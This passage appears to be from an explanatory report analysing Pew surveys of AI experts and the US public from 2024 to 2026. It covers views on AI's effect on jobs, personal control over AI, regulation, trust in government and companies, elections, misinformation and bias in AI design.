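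In Pew's September 2026 survey of 37 countries, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, the United States was the third most pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Southern (2026), in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, reports that people in high-income countries were more likely to expect job losses than those in middle-income countries. One possible reason is that richer countries have more office jobs, which language models can most easily affect.

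## Control, regulation and trust

Experts and the public disagreed widely about AI's effect on jobs. But in 2024, similar shares of both groups wanted more control over AI in their own lives and worried that the government would regulate it too little. McClain and colleagues treat these results as common ground, but two groups can have similar percentages and still hold quite different opinions.

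### Personal control

Pew asked people how much control they had in whether AI is used in their lives, and how they felt about the amount of control they had over how it is used:

| | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Have a great deal or quite a bit of control | 23% | 14% |
| Have some control | 31% | 27% |
| Have not too much control or none | 46% | 59% |
| Would like more control | 57% | 55% |
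| Are comfortable with the control they have | 38% | 19% |
| Not sure how they feel about it | 4% | 26% |

The shares of the public and AI experts who wanted more control over AI in their lives differed by only two percentage points. But experts were twice as likely to be comfortable with the control they had, and the public was far more likely to be unsure. Excluding those who were unsure, about 74% of the public and 60% of experts wanted more control.

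*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 5,023 adults from June 2025. By then 61% of the public wanted more control, up six points. The share who were unsure had fallen to 21%, so some of them may have made up their minds, and the share who were comfortable with the control they had was down to 17%. The share who felt they had little or no control was 57%, about the same as before.

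Among experts, 67% of women and 54% of men wanted more control, in line with women's greater wariness of AI in general. More experts at universities (61%) than at private companies (50%) wanted more control. Both gaps are larger than chance would likely produce in groups of that size. University and company experts felt they had about the same amount of control (47% and 46% said they had little or none), so they differed in how much they thought was enough.

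Pew did not define control, but remarks by two experts it interviewed suggest possible meanings. One was uneasy about face scans at airports and wanted to know where the data goes, and whether travellers can really refuse the photograph and still make their flight home. Another, who worked in government, wanted companies to let people opt out of AI products or correct anything in the products that misrepresents them.

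Those are at least three kinds of control: refusing AI, knowing what happens to your data, and correcting mistakes. A traveller could have one without the others, for example by refusing a face scan today without knowing who holds last year's scan. Kennedy and colleagues also found that 76% of adults thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could.

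The answers also depend on where people think they encounter AI. They can avoid a chatbot by not opening the app, but they have no such choice about software that ranks social media posts or screens loan applications. In 2024, 79% of experts thought that people in the United States interacted with AI at least several times a day, while 27% of the public thought they did so themselves. Experts felt more in control than the public even though they thought contact with AI was more frequent, perhaps because they know which settings to change and which products to avoid.

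People who want more control don't necessarily want less AI. In the 2025 survey, 73% of adults were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday activities. Among the experts, 57% wanted more control and 51% thought they would one day trust AI to make important decisions for them, so at least 8% must have held both views. These views are compatible, since a patient may want to be asked before AI reads a scan and then say yes. Only 13% of the public expected ever to trust AI with important decisions, and 63% ruled it out. Many of the experts and of the 55% of the public who wanted more control may therefore have had different reasons, with some experts wanting to direct AI and some of the public wanting to keep it away.

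### Too little regulation or too much

Pew asked whether people worried more that the U.S. government would go too far in regulating the use of AI or that it would not go far enough. Among the public, 58% worried more that it would not go far enough, 21% that it would go too far, and 21% were not sure. Among experts, the figures were 56%, 28% and 16%.

McClain and colleagues swapped the "not sure" figures in the text of their report, giving 21% for experts and 16% for the public. Their results tables are correct, since the swapped figures would make the public's answers add up to 95% and the experts' to 105%. The web version of the same chapter, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), has the same error, which Pew had not corrected by late May 2026.

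The match between the public's 58% and the experts' 56% is partly luck, given the experts' low response rate. If optimists were overrepresented among the experts who responded and were also more likely to fear heavy regulation, the true share of experts worried about too little regulation would be higher than 56%. Pew hasn't published experts' regulation answers separately for optimists and pessimists. But 56% of experts also expected AI to be good for the country, so at least 12% were both hopeful about AI and worried that the government would do too little about it.

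Pew asked people whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not go far enough. It did not ask about any law, so the 58% who chose "not go far enough" should not be counted as supporters of a particular bill. The answer depends on what people expect the government to do as well as on what they want. Suppose one voter wants only a ban on faked videos of election candidates and expects Congress to pass nothing, while another wants the government to license every powerful AI system and expects it to pass only weak rules. Both would answer "not go far enough", but they would vote differently on a licensing bill. If Congress then passed the ban on faked videos, the first voter might start to worry more about too much regulation, even though they still wanted the same rules as before.

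Pew also gave no answer option for people who thought the government would regulate AI about the right amount, or who worried equally about too much and too little regulation. One expert at a nonprofit organisation could have chosen either answer, since they told Pew that regulation should be limited so that the United States can compete, but that having no guardrails would be "wild".

Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, 64% were more worried about too little regulation of AI than too much, as were 55% of Republicans and people who lean Republican. This is good evidence that most Americans in 2024 did not see overregulation as the main danger, though it doesn't show that the two parties' voters wanted the same rules.

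In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. This result has the same limitation, because some of the 63% may want the government to slow AI down, while others may want schools, employers or lawmakers to catch up. Pew did not ask the experts about the pace of AI in its 2024 survey.

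### Confidence in government and companies

Pew asked how much confidence people had in the U.S. government to regulate AI effectively, and in U.S. companies to develop and use it responsibly:

| Confidence | Experts: government | Public: government | Experts: companies | Public: companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit | 13% | 7% | 16% | 8% |
| Some | 30% | 22% | 27% | 24% |
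| Not too much | 44% | 41% | 39% | 39% |
| None | 9% | 21% | 16% | 20% |
| Not sure | 3% | 9% | 1% | 8% |

Among the public, 62% had little or no confidence in the government and 59% had little or no confidence in companies. Among experts, the shares were 53% and 55%. The public was also more likely than experts to have no confidence at all in the government (21%, compared with 9%).

At least a fifth of the public, and at least a quarter of Republicans, must have worried about too little regulation while doubting that the government could regulate well. These views are consistent, since anyone who thinks the government is incompetent has good reason to fear that it will do too little. An expert at a university expressed both views to Pew, calling regulation very important but doubting, after watching congressional hearings, that lawmakers understood AI or would hire enough people who did.

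Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The gap was much smaller for little or no confidence in government (56% and 48%) and could be mostly due to chance.

Company staff may trust companies more because they see the safety work from the inside, because their salaries depend on the business, or because people who distrust AI companies tend not to work for them. Pew's figures can't distinguish between these explanations. One expert interviewed from a private company was less trusting, and doubted that responsibility had much influence on what companies built or how quickly they released it.

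Because of the 21-point gap, the experts' overall figure of 55% also depends on how many of them worked at universities. Two-thirds did, probably a larger share than in the field as a whole. With equal numbers from universities and companies, about half would have lacked confidence in companies, and with two-thirds from companies, about 46% would have. So it is uncertain whether most people who work on AI in the United States distrusted the companies that develop and use it, even in 2024.

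Among the public, the parties have since changed places. Gottfried and colleagues repeated both questions in February 2026:

| Little or no confidence in | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| Government, 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies, 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Companies, 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president during the 2024 survey, and Donald Trump, a Republican, was president in 2026. Between those years, distrust of the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by nine among Republicans. People were probably judging the current administration as much as the government's lasting ability to write and enforce rules. The five-point rise among all adults is therefore a poor measure of any general loss of trust in regulation.

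Distrust of companies stayed at 59% overall because Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions by similar amounts. The change of president can't explain this as directly, since it did not change who runs the companies. Democrats may have come to associate AI companies with the new administration, but Pew did not ask about that.

The experts answered before the November 2024 election, and Pew did not publish their party preferences. If their confidence in government also depended on who was president, the 53% figure may be badly out of date.

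### Elections, news, misinformation and bias

Neither group expected AI to improve elections or the news over the next 20 years:

| Expected impact | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive for elections | 11% | 9% |
| Negative for elections | 61% | 50% |
| Positive for the news people get | 18% | 10% |
| Negative for the news people get | 56% | 51% |

Among people who gave an opinion, about two-thirds of both experts and the public expected AI to harm elections. The overall share expecting harm was higher among experts, mostly because only 9% of them were unsure, compared with 23% of the public. About three-fifths of each group with an opinion expected AI to harm news.

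Majorities of experts (70%) and the public (66%) were also extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Of the seven concerns Pew listed, this was the most common among experts and the only one more common among experts than the public, though the four-point difference is too small to matter much. One expert told Pew that misinformation has always accompanied technology, but that AI lets people produce it on a far larger scale.

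These results fit the idea that experts and the public disagree most where they face different risks, since both groups vote in the same elections and can read the same false story. Impersonation is an exception, because it can happen to anyone, yet the public was more worried than experts about AI being used for it (78% and 65%). Experts may think they would recognise a fake voice or video.

Among both the public and the AI experts, 55% were extremely or very concerned about bias in decisions made by AI. The figures match by coincidence, because more men than women answered the expert survey. The female experts were much more worried about bias than the male experts, so a sample with equal numbers of men and women would have put the experts above the public.

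Pew also asked how well the people who design AI take different groups' experiences and views into account:

| Designers take these views into account well | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 75% | 42% |
| Women | 44% | 27% |
| White adults | 73% | 40% |
| Asian adults | 50% | 25% |
| Black adults | 27% | 19% |
| Hispanic adults | 25% | 17% |

Experts and the public both thought AI designers took men's views into account better than women's, and White adults' views better than those of Black or Hispanic adults. For every group, a smaller share of the public than of experts thought designers did this well, largely because around 40% of the public were unsure. Among people with an opinion, about a third of experts and a third of the public thought designers took Black adults' views into account well.

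Designers' attitudes are one possible source of bias, but one expert told Pew that the main cause was training data, which developers collect from the internet and which comes mostly from wealthy Western countries. If that is right, a more diverse team of designers might notice the bias sooner but would still need better data to remove it.
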